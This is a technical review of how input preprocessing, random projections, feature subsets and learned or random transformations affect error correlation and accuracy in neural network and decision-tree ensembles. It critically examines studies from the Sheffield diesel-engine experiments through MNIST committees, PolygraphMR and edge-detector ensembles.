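The vote had no failures in 314 trials, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/314, or just under 1%. The true rate could therefore be more than seven times the roughly 0.13% that independence predicts. It could also be higher than the raw-data member's measured error rate of 0.64%. The first test set therefore doesn't establish that the ensemble is more reliable than its best member, even ignoring how the researchers chose the other two.

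### Choosing transformations by their results

The choice of transformations is the more serious problem. Sharkey and Sharkey openly report that they picked the two "from amongst a number of others", without giving the number, because the resulting networks shared no failures with each other or with the original on the first test set. Since they selected the networks for this property, the absence of shared failures on that set can't count as a finding.

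They add that many transformations produced either data that a network could not learn or a network whose errors correlated highly with those of the original. This is at least as informative as the perfect vote, because it shows that only some transformations separated the errors. The comparison with random starts is also uneven, since the published correlations for transformations come from two successes, while those for random starts come from every start. A fairer comparison would include all the transformations the group tried.

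Selection can easily mislead here. The raw-data member made only two errors, so a candidate passes the comparison with it by getting those two inputs right. If a transformation's network has a 50% chance of repeating each of those errors and makes six errors in all, its true correlation with the raw-data member is about 0.28, but it still has a one in four chance of passing. Among ten such candidates, if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The researcher would then report a correlation of −0.01.

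The ensemble with different sensors has the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers again found three networks, one for each kind of input, that shared no errors on the first test set. But with 81 networks of each kind, they had 531,441 possible groups of three to choose from. Three average networks with independent errors would have about a three in four chance of sharing no errors, so such groups must have been easy to find. The sensor result is still better supported than the transformation result, because most of the correlations were near zero before anyone selected a group.

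If some transformations work and others don't, it is still sensible to try many and keep the best. Sharkey and Sharkey recommend training a pool of networks, discarding those that fail to learn, and calculating the error correlation for every pair. From the pairs with correlations near zero, they would assemble groups of three and look for one with few or no coincident failures. They accept that this takes time and computing power, but consider it justified in safety-related work and less expensive than writing several independent programs.

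The search may well find networks with lasting differences, but their results will look better on the data used for the search than on new data. Measuring the real benefit requires a test set that was not used to choose the networks.

### What the second test set adds

The group kept its second test set of 100 inputs for this purpose. The vote was right on all of them, a result that the selection problem does not affect. But 100 inputs are very few for networks this accurate. The raw-data member, with an error rate of 0.64%, would alone get all 100 right about half of the time. Members whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would also show no coincident failures at least half of the time. Taken alone, the second test cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 3%.

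Supporting a claim of independence would have required a much larger test set. Even with no coincident failures, it would take about 2,400 test inputs to show with 95% confidence that such failures are no more common than independence predicts. The whole study had only 1,764 examples, including those used for training. Truly independent members would be expected to fail together three times in 2,400 inputs, so they would pass this test only about one time in twenty. A fair test has to allow for some coincident failures, which requires still more data.

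Sharkey and Sharkey call their ensemble's level of diversity an estimate, and they describe its dependence on the particular test sets as "an admitted weakness" of the approach. They argue in defence that all neural networks, and software in general, depend on testing. That is true, but measuring shared failures takes far more test data than measuring accuracy. They also take the low correlations between sensors to imply that the networks fail independently, which their data do not establish.

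By 2000 the Sheffield group had turned the search into a general procedure called "test and select". They tested possible ensembles on a validation set, selected the best, and measured its performance on a separate test set. Because the validation result was used to choose the ensemble, only the test result counted as evidence of how well it worked. The group applied the procedure to the diesel engine, with networks trained on three data sources, and to a robot that had to work out where it was. Combining networks improved the results in both cases. The engine example used different data sources, though, so it was not a new test of autoencoders or random networks.

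### From the simulator to a real engine

The 1997 account doesn't include a control ensemble of the same size whose members all receive the original data, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from the transformations and how much from voting. Brown and colleagues describe a Sheffield engine experiment that comes closer to this control, in which two members learned from the original data and a third from data that had passed through an untrained network. They report that such an ensemble can outperform one that uses only untransformed data. This is better evidence for random transformations than a comparison with a single average network, but it concerns accuracy and doesn't show that the errors were independent.

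The group also moved from simulated data to real engines. Chandroth, Sharkey and Sharkey (1999) induced several common faults in a four-stroke diesel engine and recorded its vibrations. They compared three ways of preparing the signal for a network: features chosen with expert knowledge, wavelet analysis (which breaks a signal into short waves of different lengths), and principal components (the combinations of measurements that vary most). Wavelets gave the best results, so the choice of input form mattered on a real engine too. However, comparing how well each form works does not show how many errors the resulting networks share.

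Sharkey, Chandroth and Sharkey (2000), in *A Multi-Net System for the Fault Diagnosis of a Diesel Engine*, again used cylinder pressure data. They introduced two faults separately in a real engine, a leaking exhaust valve and a leaking fuel injector nozzle, and trained networks to distinguish them from normal running. The combined system outperformed its component networks, the decision-tree program C5.0 and a human expert. However, some of the networks had learned only part of the task, so the system benefited from dividing up the problem as well as from redundancy. The result supports using several networks for engine diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether an autoencoder or a random network makes their errors less alike.

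## How do learned and random transformations change what a network gets wrong?

A transformation can change a network's errors by discarding part of the input, or by keeping all of it and changing which functions are easy to learn. In the diesel engine experiment, only some transformations made the networks err on different inputs. For one common type of network, rotating the inputs has no more effect than retraining from new random weights. Transformations that do make networks err on different inputs often also make each network less accurate. Much of the evidence comes from decision trees and other simple classifiers, not from neural networks.

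### Discarding information or rearranging it

Suppose a network in the ensemble receives only half of the measurements in each input. Two inputs that differ only in the other half become identical, so the network has to give them the same label. If their correct labels differ, it will get at least one of them wrong however long it trains. But if the missing half was mostly noise, the network may make fewer errors because it can no longer fit that noise.

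A transformation that loses no information can still change what a network learns, because training finds some functions more easily than others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces the training error by repeatedly changing each weight in small steps proportional to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. If one of the input measurements is multiplied by ten, the network can still represent exactly the same functions, because dividing the matching weights by ten cancels the change. But the gradient for those weights is ten times as large, and each change to them has ten times the effect on the output. The network therefore starts out learning from that measurement a hundred times as fast, and with limited data and training time it may end up with a different function.

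### Why a rotation adds nothing

A rotation turns the inputs around the origin without stretching them. If an image is a list x of pixel values, rotating it means multiplying x by a matrix R whose transpose Rᵀ is also its inverse. Each new number can mix all the pixels, so a rotated photograph may look like static even though it contains all of the original information. But rotating the inputs to a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every input number, does not create a different ensemble member.

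Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, stated without proof that networks trained by gradient descent have this property if their starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a Gaussian. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give the argument, which is short:

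1. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Take a second network that has WRᵀ in place of W but is otherwise identical, and give it the rotated input Rx. Its first layer computes WRᵀRx = Wx, so all later layers receive the same numbers and the output is the same.
2. A training step changes W by some matrix D, which is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by the transpose of an input. The error signals are the same in both networks, and the second network's inputs are rotated, so its matrix changes by DRᵀ. The new matrices are W + D and (W + D)Rᵀ. The two networks therefore still give the same outputs, after this step and every later one.
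3. If the entries of W are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, WRᵀ has the same distribution as W. Each is as likely a starting point as the other.

Training on rotated inputs is therefore as likely to produce any given function as training on the originals. The difficulty function is also the same, so a member trained on rotated inputs shares as many errors with the others, on average, as a member that differs only in its starting weights.

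The proof also covers momentum, a penalty on the squared weights, reflections, and any fixed reshuffling of the pixels. Mirroring every image is one such reshuffling, so training a fully connected member only on mirrored images adds no more diversity than giving it a new random start.

Li and colleagues point out that the predictions of such a network depend on the inputs only through their inner products, which determine the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. A transformation therefore changes what the network tends to learn only if it changes those lengths or angles. Stretching one measurement does this, as do most non-linear transformations and any that discard information.

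### Where rotations do matter

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which works because neighbouring pixels are related. A general rotation of the vector of pixel values mixes distant pixels, and no set of small filters can undo that.

Li and colleagues show how much a network can gain from this structure. In one of their tasks, the label depends on which half of the input has the larger sum of squares. The number of training examples a fully connected network needs grows at least with the square of the input's length, because a method that ignores rotations has to learn all rotated versions of the task at once, while the number a small convolutional network needs doesn't grow with the input's length. Li and colleagues also trained both types to tell which of two colour channels was stronger in 32 × 32 images, and the convolutional networks did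 consistently better on both photographs and random noise. Randomly rotating the pixels would make a convolutional member different from the others, but would probably remove this advantage.

Mirroring is again a special case because mirroring the filters cancels the effect of mirroring the images, so the proof applies almost unchanged. A convolutional member trained only on mirrored images should behave much like one trained on the original images from another random start, apart from small asymmetries in how some networks skip pixels.

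The effect of a rotation also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. A rotation mixes the gradients of different weights, so step 2 of the proof fails. A fully connected network trained with Adam is still insensitive to reshuffled inputs and flipped signs, but not to rotations in general. A rotation could therefore change the errors, though the theory doesn't predict by how much.

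Decision trees are far more sensitive to rotation. A typical tree classifies an input with a series of tests, each comparing one measurement with a threshold, so all its boundaries run parallel to the axes. It can only approximate a diagonal boundary as a staircase, which takes many tests. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees makes that boundary parallel to an axis, so the tree needs only one test.

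In *Rotation Forest*, Rodríguez, Kuncheva and Alonso (2006) used this sensitivity to build an ensemble of trees. For each tree, their method randomly splits the features (the input measurements) into groups of three. It finds each group's principal components from a random sample of the data and keeps all the components to avoid losing information. The tree then trains on the whole data set in these new coordinates.

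Among ensembles of ten unpruned trees, Rotation Forest was the most accurate on 23 of 33 data sets. AdaBoost, a form of boosting, was best on eight. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the examples, was best on one, as was Random Forest, which also limits each split in a tree to a random choice of features.

Rodríguez and colleagues used kappa to measure the agreement between trees on five data sets. Kappa is 1 if two classifiers always give the same label and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The trees in Rotation Forest generally agreed with each other more than those in AdaBoost or Random Forest, but were individually more accurate. They were also slightly more accurate and slightly more diverse than the trees in bagging. Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that individual accuracy is probably more important than diversity.

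However, kappa includes agreement on right answers as well as shared errors. With two equally common classes and two classifiers whose errors are fully independent, kappa is 0.36 if each classifier has 20% error and 0.81 if each has 5%. Some of the extra agreement in Rotation Forest may therefore come from its trees being right more often rather than from their making the same errors.

Rodríguez and colleagues left the use of Rotation Forest with neural networks to future work. As long as the method keeps every component, its transformation only rotates or reflects the inputs. By the proof, using ten such transformations is then equivalent to using ten random starts for fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent.

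### Giving each member some of the features

The simplest way to discard information is to drop features. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) trained each of 100 decision trees on all the training examples, using a random half of the features. A tree gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in the features it lacks, so each tree generalizes differently.

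On four data sets with separate test examples, these forests were more accurate than a single tree, though only slightly on the one with nine features. They also beat forests built by bootstrapping (the resampling used in bagging) and boosting. Ho measured how often two trees in the same forest gave the same label to a test input:

| Data set | Features | Random halves of the features | Bootstrapping | Boosting |
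|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 180 | 75% | 91% | 90% |
| Letters | 16 | 66% | 82% | 80% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 99.3% | 99.98% | 99.96% |

On the first two data sets, dropping features made the trees disagree much more than resampling the examples did. But when two trees disagree, at least one is wrong. The letter trees disagreed on 34% of inputs, so their average error must have been at least 17%. Low agreement can therefore result from inaccurate trees as well as from separate errors, and we can't tell which from Ho's figures.

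Ho was aware of the trade-off. On the DNA data, trees that split their inputs by clustering agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 88% for trees that used a standard splitting rule, but the forests of clustering trees were less accurate. For all eight splitting rules, using about half of the features was the best choice or close to it. On 14 other datasets, random subspaces were sometimes better than resampling and sometimes worse, and they did best with many features and many examples. Ho attributes this to redundancy in such data. If several features carry the same information, a tree can lose half of them and still classify well.

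*Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) criticizes many ensembles, including forests that use random subsets of features, for becoming diverse only "by happenstance". One way to leave less to chance is to use the labels to choose the features.

Tumer and Oza (2001), in *Input Decimated Ensembles*, did this with neural networks. They trained one network for each class, or several, and gave it the features that correlated most strongly with the presence of that class. Every network still learned to distinguish all the classes, and the ensemble averaged their outputs. In two sets of underwater sonar recordings, the task was to tell apart cracking ice, porpoises and two kinds of whale. Here the networks lost only two or three of about 25 features:

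| | First set, all features | First set, chosen features | Second set, all features | Second set, chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one network | 7.47% | 8.38% | 9.95% | 9.73% |
| Error of four, averaged | 7.05% | 7.10% | 9.26% | 8.80% |
| Error of eight, averaged | 7.17% | 6.99% | 8.94% | 8.62% |
| Correlation between members | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

In the first set, dropping three features lowered the correlation considerably but made each network worse. With four members the two effects cancelled out, and with eight the ensemble improved by 0.18 percentage points. With the Bayes error set to 3%, a value chosen here to fit the results, Tumer and Ghosh's formula for averaged outputs comes within about 0.13 points of all four ensemble errors. A correlation of 0.68 is still far from independence.

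Removing more features sometimes worked better. On one set of gene sequences with 60 features, the best ensemble gave each network only ten. On satellite images with 36 features, ensembles built this way did worse than a single network trained on all the features, except for the ensemble that used 27, which did about as well. This happened because the method often picked several features that carried the same information.

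Tumer and Oza also constructed data with 100 features, 70 of them pure noise. As they removed the noise features, the networks became more correlated because they shared more useful information, but the ensemble became more accurate. Lower correlation isn't always better, because noise can also make networks disagree.

### What an autoencoder keeps

Because an autoencoder trains without labels, it may lose what distinguishes the classes. For example, a linear autoencoder with k hidden units, trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error, keeps the k directions in which the data vary most (the leading principal components), whether or not the classes differ along them. Its outputs lie on a flat k-dimensional surface, and the best reconstruction of an input is the nearest point on that surface. By Pythagoras's theorem, an input's squared distance from the average input equals the squared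 distance along the surface plus the squared reconstruction error. The total is fixed, so minimising the error maximises the variance kept.

The directions in which inputs vary most may not separate the classes. For example, inputs might have two measurements. The first has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the class, while the second is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit keeps only the first measurement, so it preserves 99% of the variance but no information about the class.

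Tumer and Oza tested principal components, and the results depended on the data. On the gene sequences with 60 features, a single network trained on 20 components was 7% less accurate than one trained on all the features, while a network trained on chosen features was 3% more accurate. On the satellite images, ensembles trained on components beat those trained on chosen features. The first component of those images held 91.6% of the variance and happened to be useful for classification.

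Principal components also provide only one new version of the input. Two linear autoencoders trained separately on the same data learn the same subspace, so their codes differ only in how they mix and scale the same components. One ensemble member trained on such a code may differ usefully from a member trained on raw data, but a second member trained this way is unlikely to add much.

The Sheffield autoencoder had non-linear hidden units, so its code didn't have to match the principal components. Non-linear units can bend and compress the data, which changes the lengths and angles that affect training. With enough of these units, the code may keep almost all the information in the input and still lead a classifier to learn a different function. But the autoencoder is still trained to reconstruct the input, and dropping a faint detail that distinguishes two classes adds little to the reconstruction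 error.

### Random projections

A random projection multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, usually to produce a shorter list of numbers. If the list isn't too short, the projection roughly preserves the distances between inputs. Each output number is a randomly weighted sum of the input's numbers. The squared difference between two inputs' sums is, on average, proportional to the squared distance between the inputs. Averaging these squared differences over d output numbers estimates that squared distance with a typical relative error of √(2/d), which is 63% for five numbers, 20% for 50 and 1% for 18,000.

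The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee for all pairs at once. Cannings (2019), in *Random projections*, gives the example of 1,000 inputs with a million measurements each. Projecting each input to about 18,000 numbers keeps every squared distance within 10% of its original value, with at least 99% probability. The required length of each projected input grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs and does not depend on the original number of measurements.

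In an ensemble of fully connected networks, a projection that preserves all lengths and distances also preserves angles, so it should act almost like a rotation and add little diversity. We can only expect this, because the proof covers only exact rotations. A projection to a few numbers makes the members differ, but may leave them with little to learn from. Cannings reports that when the inputs have many measurements, most projections to a few dimensions lead to classifiers no better than guessing.

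Cannings and Samworth (2015), in *Random-projection ensemble classification*, therefore keep only projections that yield accurate classifiers. By default, their method draws 500 groups of 50 random projections to five dimensions. It trains a classifier on each projection, estimates its error from the training data, and keeps the best one in each group. The 500 selected classifiers then vote, with a threshold also set from the training data. Unlike the Sheffield group, who selected for a lack of shared errors, Cannings and Samworth select for accuracy, and they test the ensemble on data not used for selection.

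The members of these ensembles were linear and quadratic discriminant classifiers, which fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples. None were neural networks. One of the ensembles had the lowest error in 23 of 36 combinations of dataset and training-set size. That is a good result, although at least three versions of the method were tested each time, which made it more likely that one of them would come first.

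The benefit of random projections varied widely. With 50 training examples of radar signals, they reduced the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 21.8% to 13.1%. But with 200 examples of protein measurements from mice, they raised the error of linear discriminant analysis from 6.5% to 25.2%. They also did badly on images of handwritten digits in which most features were zero, because a random projection mixes the zeros with the nonzero values and destroys that pattern.

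These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show how many errors the members shared. Selecting projections may make the members more alike, since the selected projections probably capture the same useful directions. Cannings and Samworth prove that, with an ordinary majority threshold, the ensemble's expected error above the Bayes error is at most twice that of an average member. The bound holds however strongly the errors are correlated, but it allows the vote to be less accurate than a single member.

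### Random networks

A random untrained network adds a non-linear step to a random projection. Each unit computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped one in the engine experiment's autoencoder. The curve changes lengths and angles even if the layer is very wide, so a member trained on the result can learn a different function from one trained on the raw data.

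Ten random networks don't necessarily provide ten different kinds of ensemble member. The inner product of two transformed inputs is a sum over the random units. In a wide layer with Gaussian weights, the average over units is close to a fixed value that depends only on the lengths of the two original inputs and the angle between them. Another random layer of the same width gives nearly the same value. Since the predictions of a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent depend on its inputs only through their inner products, members trained on different wide random layers should behave almost like members trained by a single method from different random starts.

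Narrow random layers differ more from one another, but they also discard more of the input, without regard to the labels. This is consistent with the engine experiment, in which many transformations failed.

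## Does ordinary preprocessing make networks share fewer errors?

Networks trained on differently preprocessed images usually share fewer errors than networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In the experiments that measured this most directly, training one of two networks on edges lowered their error correlation from 0.55–0.60 to 0.24–0.39. Whether the ensemble becomes more accurate depends mostly on how much the preprocessing reduces its members' accuracy. Stretching handwritten digits barely reduces it, so the ensemble improves. Reducing photographs to their edges makes the members much less accurate, and the ensemble's gain disappears when there is plenty of training data.

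### Seven versions of the same digits

The best-controlled comparison is in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). It used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In the original images, the longer side of each digit is 20 pixels, so the width varies with the handwriting. The researchers made six more versions of the data by stretching or squeezing every digit except the 1s to a fixed width of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 pixels. They trained one network on each of the seven versions and tested it on digits in that same version. The ensemble averaged the seven networks' outputs.

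The members were fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 800 units. A fixed reshuffling of the pixels would have had no effect on such networks, as the previous section explained. Setting the width is different because the amount of stretching depends on the digit. A narrow 4 and a wide 4 look more alike afterward, which changes the distances between inputs and discards the original width.

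In the main experiments, the networks also trained on random distortions. Before every pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, scaled and warped each digit. This is ordinary augmentation, and all of these ensembles used it. They differed as follows (the means and reductions are calculated from the published error rates):

| What differed between the seven members | Mean error of one member | Error of the ensemble | Reduction |
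|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 0.69% | 0.56% | 19% |
| Split into training and validation data | 0.73% | 0.53% | 27% |
| Strength of the distortions | 0.74% | 0.49% | 33% |
| Width of the digits | 0.67% | 0.43% | 36% |

The first and last rows compare two ensembles of seven networks with the same architecture and training method, and almost the same average accuracy. The ensemble with different random starts makes 56 errors, and the one with different widths makes 43. Since better members can't explain this gap, the errors of the different-width networks probably overlap less, although Cireşan and colleagues did not report how many errors their networks shared. With the Bayes error set to zero, Tumer and Ghosh's formula gives a correlation between the members' estimation errors of about 0.78 for the random starts and 0.58 for the different widths, which is clearly lower but still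 far from zero.

The design is strong, but there was only one ensemble of each kind, and the difference was only 13 images. If the two ensembles shared 40 errors, chance alone would split the remaining errors this unevenly about once in 200 times, or about once in 20 if they shared 30. Different widths also beat different distortion strengths by only six images, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer a fixed transformation of the input over augmenting each member's data differently.

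Cireşan and colleagues made the same comparison without distortions. Seven networks with different random starts had an ensemble error of 1.70%, and seven trained on different versions of the data had 1.31%. This drop is larger than the one from 0.56% to 0.43%, but it is weaker evidence because preprocessing also improved the individual networks. Their mean error fell from 1.80% to 1.55%, which accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.39-point difference. The rest still supports the same conclusion, since averaging removed 15% of the networks' mean error with different versions and only 6% with different random starts.

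The researchers left the ones unstretched, presumably because a one stretched to 20 pixels is a black block, but they don't explain how the program recognised a one in the test set before classifying it. It could have used a simple rule, such as leaving very narrow digits alone. If it used the true labels instead, the networks received information about the correct answer. That could have helped them individually, but those in the matched comparison were hardly better than networks trained on the original images.

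The group then repeated the method with much larger networks of five hidden layers. The ensemble's error was 0.31%, the best published result on MNIST at the time. Its best member, trained on the original images, had an error of 0.35%, so the ensemble misclassified four fewer digits. There was no ensemble of seven large networks trained on a single version of the images to compare it with.

### More versions or just more networks?

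A year later the group turned to convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained five networks on each of the seven versions of MNIST, 35 in all, and averaged their outputs. They also tested every smaller combination of versions:

| Versions of the data | Networks in the ensemble | Mean error of such ensembles |
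|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 15 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 6 | 30 | 0.24% |
| 7 | 35 | 0.23% |

Cireşan and colleagues conclude that more preprocessing lowers the error. But each added version of the data also adds five networks, and the paper has no ensemble of 35 networks trained on a single version. We therefore can't tell from the table alone how much of the improvement comes from the preprocessing and how much from the extra networks.

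Under Tumer and Ghosh's formula, averaging N networks removes an amount of error proportional to 1 − 1/N, whatever the Bayes error. A single network had a mean error of 0.44%, and five networks on one version had 0.33%, so the formula gives a rough estimate of 0.31% for 35 networks on one version. If this is right, the extra networks explain about 0.02 percentage points of the drop from 0.33% to 0.23%, and the extra versions explain most of the rest.

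This is weak evidence, since a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image. Two of the seven single-version ensembles, with widths of 12 and 20 pixels, reached an error rate of 0.26% with only five networks each, which is three errors more than the full ensemble of 35. The five networks trained on original images barely gained from averaging. Their error rates averaged 0.47%, the ensemble's was 0.46%, and two of the networks did better than that alone.

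Adding more widths also soon stopped helping. The researchers added the odd widths from 11 to 19 pixels, with five networks each, which brought the total to 60 networks. The error was 0.24%, one more misclassified image than with 35 networks. A digit 13 pixels wide looks much like one 12 or 14 pixels wide, so networks trained on these widths presumably make much the same errors.

Cireşan and colleagues infer that the gain comes from combining networks and not from the more varied data the ensemble as a whole was trained on. They trained one network on all seven versions at once, which amounts to using the versions as augmentation. Its error was 0.52%, more than double the ensemble's and worse than the average member's. Their inference seems right, though they tested only one small network this way, and the errors of single networks trained on one version ranged from 0.29% to 0.59%.

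### Traffic signs and photographs

The same paper applies the method to photographs of traffic signs, where preprocessing has an obvious purpose because brightness and contrast vary greatly. The researchers made four new versions of each image: one with the range of brightness stretched, two with the distribution of brightness evened out (over the whole image in one, tile by tile in the other), and one with edges emphasised. They trained five networks on each of the five versions, including the original, for an ensemble of 25.

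It misclassified 68 of 12,569 test images, or 0.54%, about half as many as people did. *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification*, the group's article on the contest, which the system won, credits the mixture of versions with making the system insensitive to contrast and illumination. That is plausible, but again there was no ensemble of 25 networks trained only on the original images to compare it with, so the contribution of preprocessing is unknown.

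The ensemble was usually very confident, but much less so on the signs it still got wrong. Rejecting the least confident 1% of images reduced the error rate to 0.24%, and rejecting 6.67% left a single mistake.

The results were different on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". The researchers trained four networks on the original images and one on each of the four contrast-adjusted versions. The networks trained on the original images had errors of 15.6% to 16.1%, while the others had errors of 16.5% to 20.3%, about three points worse on average. Even so, the ensemble of all eight had an error of 11.2%, far below the 15.6% of its best member.

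An ensemble of eight networks trained on the original images might have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that weaker members with different errors helped. That ensemble would have needed an error 30% below its members' mean of 15.9%. On another task in the same paper, recognising toys, ensembles of only four networks without any preprocessing cut their members' error by 21% and 24%. A 30% cut with eight networks is therefore plausible, and the adjusted images may have contributed nothing.

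*Evaluating the Effects of Convolutional Neural Network Committees* makes this missing comparison on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, testing ensembles trained on one version of the images against mixed ensembles. One problem it reports is that small ensembles of accurate networks are unreliable. The MNIST results are consistent with this, since a few images determine the ranking.

### Using disagreement to catch errors

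An ensemble can also use differences between its members to decide when not to answer. PolygraphMR, which Latifi, Zamirai and Mahlke published in 2020, does this with preprocessed images. *Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems* (Latifi, 2023) gives a full account.

A network's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Latifi examined six well-known networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearly 10% of each network's answers were wrong but had a confidence above 60%. More accurate networks had a larger proportion of confident errors.

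Extra copies of the same network helped only a little. With a small network on CIFAR-10, wrong answers fell from 25.2% of images to about 20% when up to 30 randomly restarted copies voted by majority. Accepting an answer only when all the copies agreed cut wrong answers to 1% of images, but accepted correct answers also fell, from 74.7% to 40.4%. Latifi wanted networks that would disagree when they were wrong but less often when they were right.

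PolygraphMR starts from a pool of simple transformations, including mirroring, contrast adjustments and gamma correction (which raises each pixel's brightness to a fixed power). It trains a copy of the original network on each version. It then chooses the members in two steps:

1. For each transformation, it compares the new network's confidence with the original's on every image. A good candidate is less confident where the original was wrong and about as confident where it was right.
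2. Starting with the original network, it adds whichever candidate most reduces the number of undetected errors, and repeats this until the ensemble has the required size.

The decision rule has two thresholds. A member's vote for a label counts only if its confidence reaches the first threshold. The label with the most votes becomes the answer, and the system marks it as reliable only if the number of votes reaches the second threshold. An undetected error is a wrong answer marked as reliable. The designer tries many pairs of thresholds on validation data and picks one that balances undetected errors against rejected correct answers.

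Latifi tested this on six networks, from a small digit classifier to ResNet34 on ImageNet. To make the comparison fair, every system had to accept as many correct answers as the original network gave. These are the average results:

| System | Undetected errors, compared with the original network |
|---|---|
| Original network | 100% |
| Four copies with different random starts | 71% |
| Four members with different preprocessing | 59% |
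| Six members with different preprocessing | 52% |

Four preprocessed members catch 41% of the original network's errors, but four plain copies already catch 29%, so preprocessing and the new decision rule together account for only the remaining 12 points. In a separate test with six members on CIFAR-10, Latifi attributes a gain of 18.5% to preprocessing and 4.1% to the decision rule. In the same test, six preprocessed members did better than 100 plain copies that used the new rule, as one would expect if adding more copies made by the same method soon stops reducing errors.

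The choice of transformations is harder to explain. A mirrored version appears in the selected ensembles for five of the six networks. The previous section's argument implies that a convolutional network trained only on mirrored images should behave almost like another random start. Two of the ImageNet networks were already trained with random mirroring, so the mirrored member was trained on essentially the same data as the original. The ensembles for these two networks consist of the original, two mirrored members (one left to right, one top to bottom) and one member with gamma correction, which is the only one that should count as a new method.

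Latifi was also surprised that mirroring helped, and attributes the benefit to networks' sensitivity to small changes in the input. But randomly restarted copies would show the same sensitivity. The gain may come mostly from the gamma member and the decision rule, or the search may have picked candidates that happened to do well. Latifi doesn't say which data the search used, so it is hard to judge how much selection inflates the result. Running the same search over several plain copies would have been a better control.

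Running four networks takes about four times as much energy and time as running one. PolygraphMR reduces this by using less precise arithmetic and by starting with only two networks, which is enough for most images, and running the others only when needed. With these savings, the system needs about 1.9 times the energy and time of the original network and still catches about a third of that network's errors.

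The undetected errors also suggest that the members' errors are not independent. At least two members have to agree before PolygraphMR accepts an answer. If their errors were independent, two members would rarely pick the same wrong label out of 1,000. Yet on ResNet34, the four preprocessed members let through 53% of the original number of errors.

### Counting the shared errors

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) measured the overlap in errors directly. They trained networks on the output of two edge detectors, which preserve the shapes in an image but remove most of its colour and texture. Canny produces a black-and-white outline, while Sobel produces softer edges that keep some texture. For each pair of networks, they calculated the correlation between correct answers on the test set. This equals the correlation between errors, because swapping "right"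 and "wrong" for both networks leaves the correlation unchanged.

They began with only 1,000 labelled training images, from CIFAR-10 or from STL-10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes), and later used the full CIFAR-10 training set. The "both wrong" column below is calculated from their correlations and error rates:

| Training data | Pair of networks | Error correlation | Both wrong | Error of the pair combined |
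|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | Two standard | 0.60 | 38% | 46.0% |
| | Standard and Sobel | 0.26 | 29% | 41.8% |
| STL-10, 1,000 images | Two standard | 0.55 | 34% | 42.9% |
| | Standard and Canny | 0.31 | 28% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full set | Two standard | 0.58 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| | Standard and Sobel | 0.37 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

With little training data, preprocessing makes the networks share fewer errors. The networks trained on edges are about as accurate as the standard ones, the correlation between errors drops by roughly half, and the pair makes fewer errors. Both networks in the CIFAR-10 pair are wrong on 29% of images, compared with the 23% expected if their errors were independent. Preprocessing removes more than half of the excess over independence.

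With the full training set, the correlation is still much lower, but the mixed pair does slightly worse than two standard networks because the Sobel network is less accurate, with an error of 13.8% compared with 8.3% for the standard one. It makes so many more errors that the rate of coincident failures hardly falls. It is also wrong alone on about 9% of images, and the ensemble is correct on those only if it gives the standard network's answer. In a pair of standard networks, each is wrong alone on only about 3%. On ImageNet, too, a standard and a Sobel network together (62.9% correct) did no better than two standard ones (63.4%).

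Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their edge detectors reduce accuracy too much on these larger data sets and call for better ones. Perhaps no edge detector can avoid this. A small training set has too few examples for a network to learn what colour and texture mean, so removing them reduces accuracy only a little. With a large training set, the standard network learns to use this information, which the network trained on edges never receives.

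The two edge versions also made similar errors, with a correlation of 0.32 on the small CIFAR-10 set, higher than that of either with the standard network. The lowest correlation, 0.14, was between Canny and BagNet, a network that can only use small patches of the image and so relies on texture. BagNet's restriction comes from its architecture, not from preprocessing. This pair was also the most accurate on STL-10, with 61.4% correct. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 50.6%, less than a single standard network, because both members were weak.

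In another experiment, preprocessing completely removed the cause of an error. Jain and colleagues tinted the STL-10 training images with a different colour for each class, but left the test images alone. Standard networks learned the tint and classified only 14% of the test images correctly. Canny networks, which receive no colour, classified 56% correctly. After further training on unlabelled images without the tint, the standard network reached 18%, the Canny network 57%, and the two combined 44%. The two networks made different errors, but the standard network was so inaccurate that combining them was worse than using the Canny network alone.

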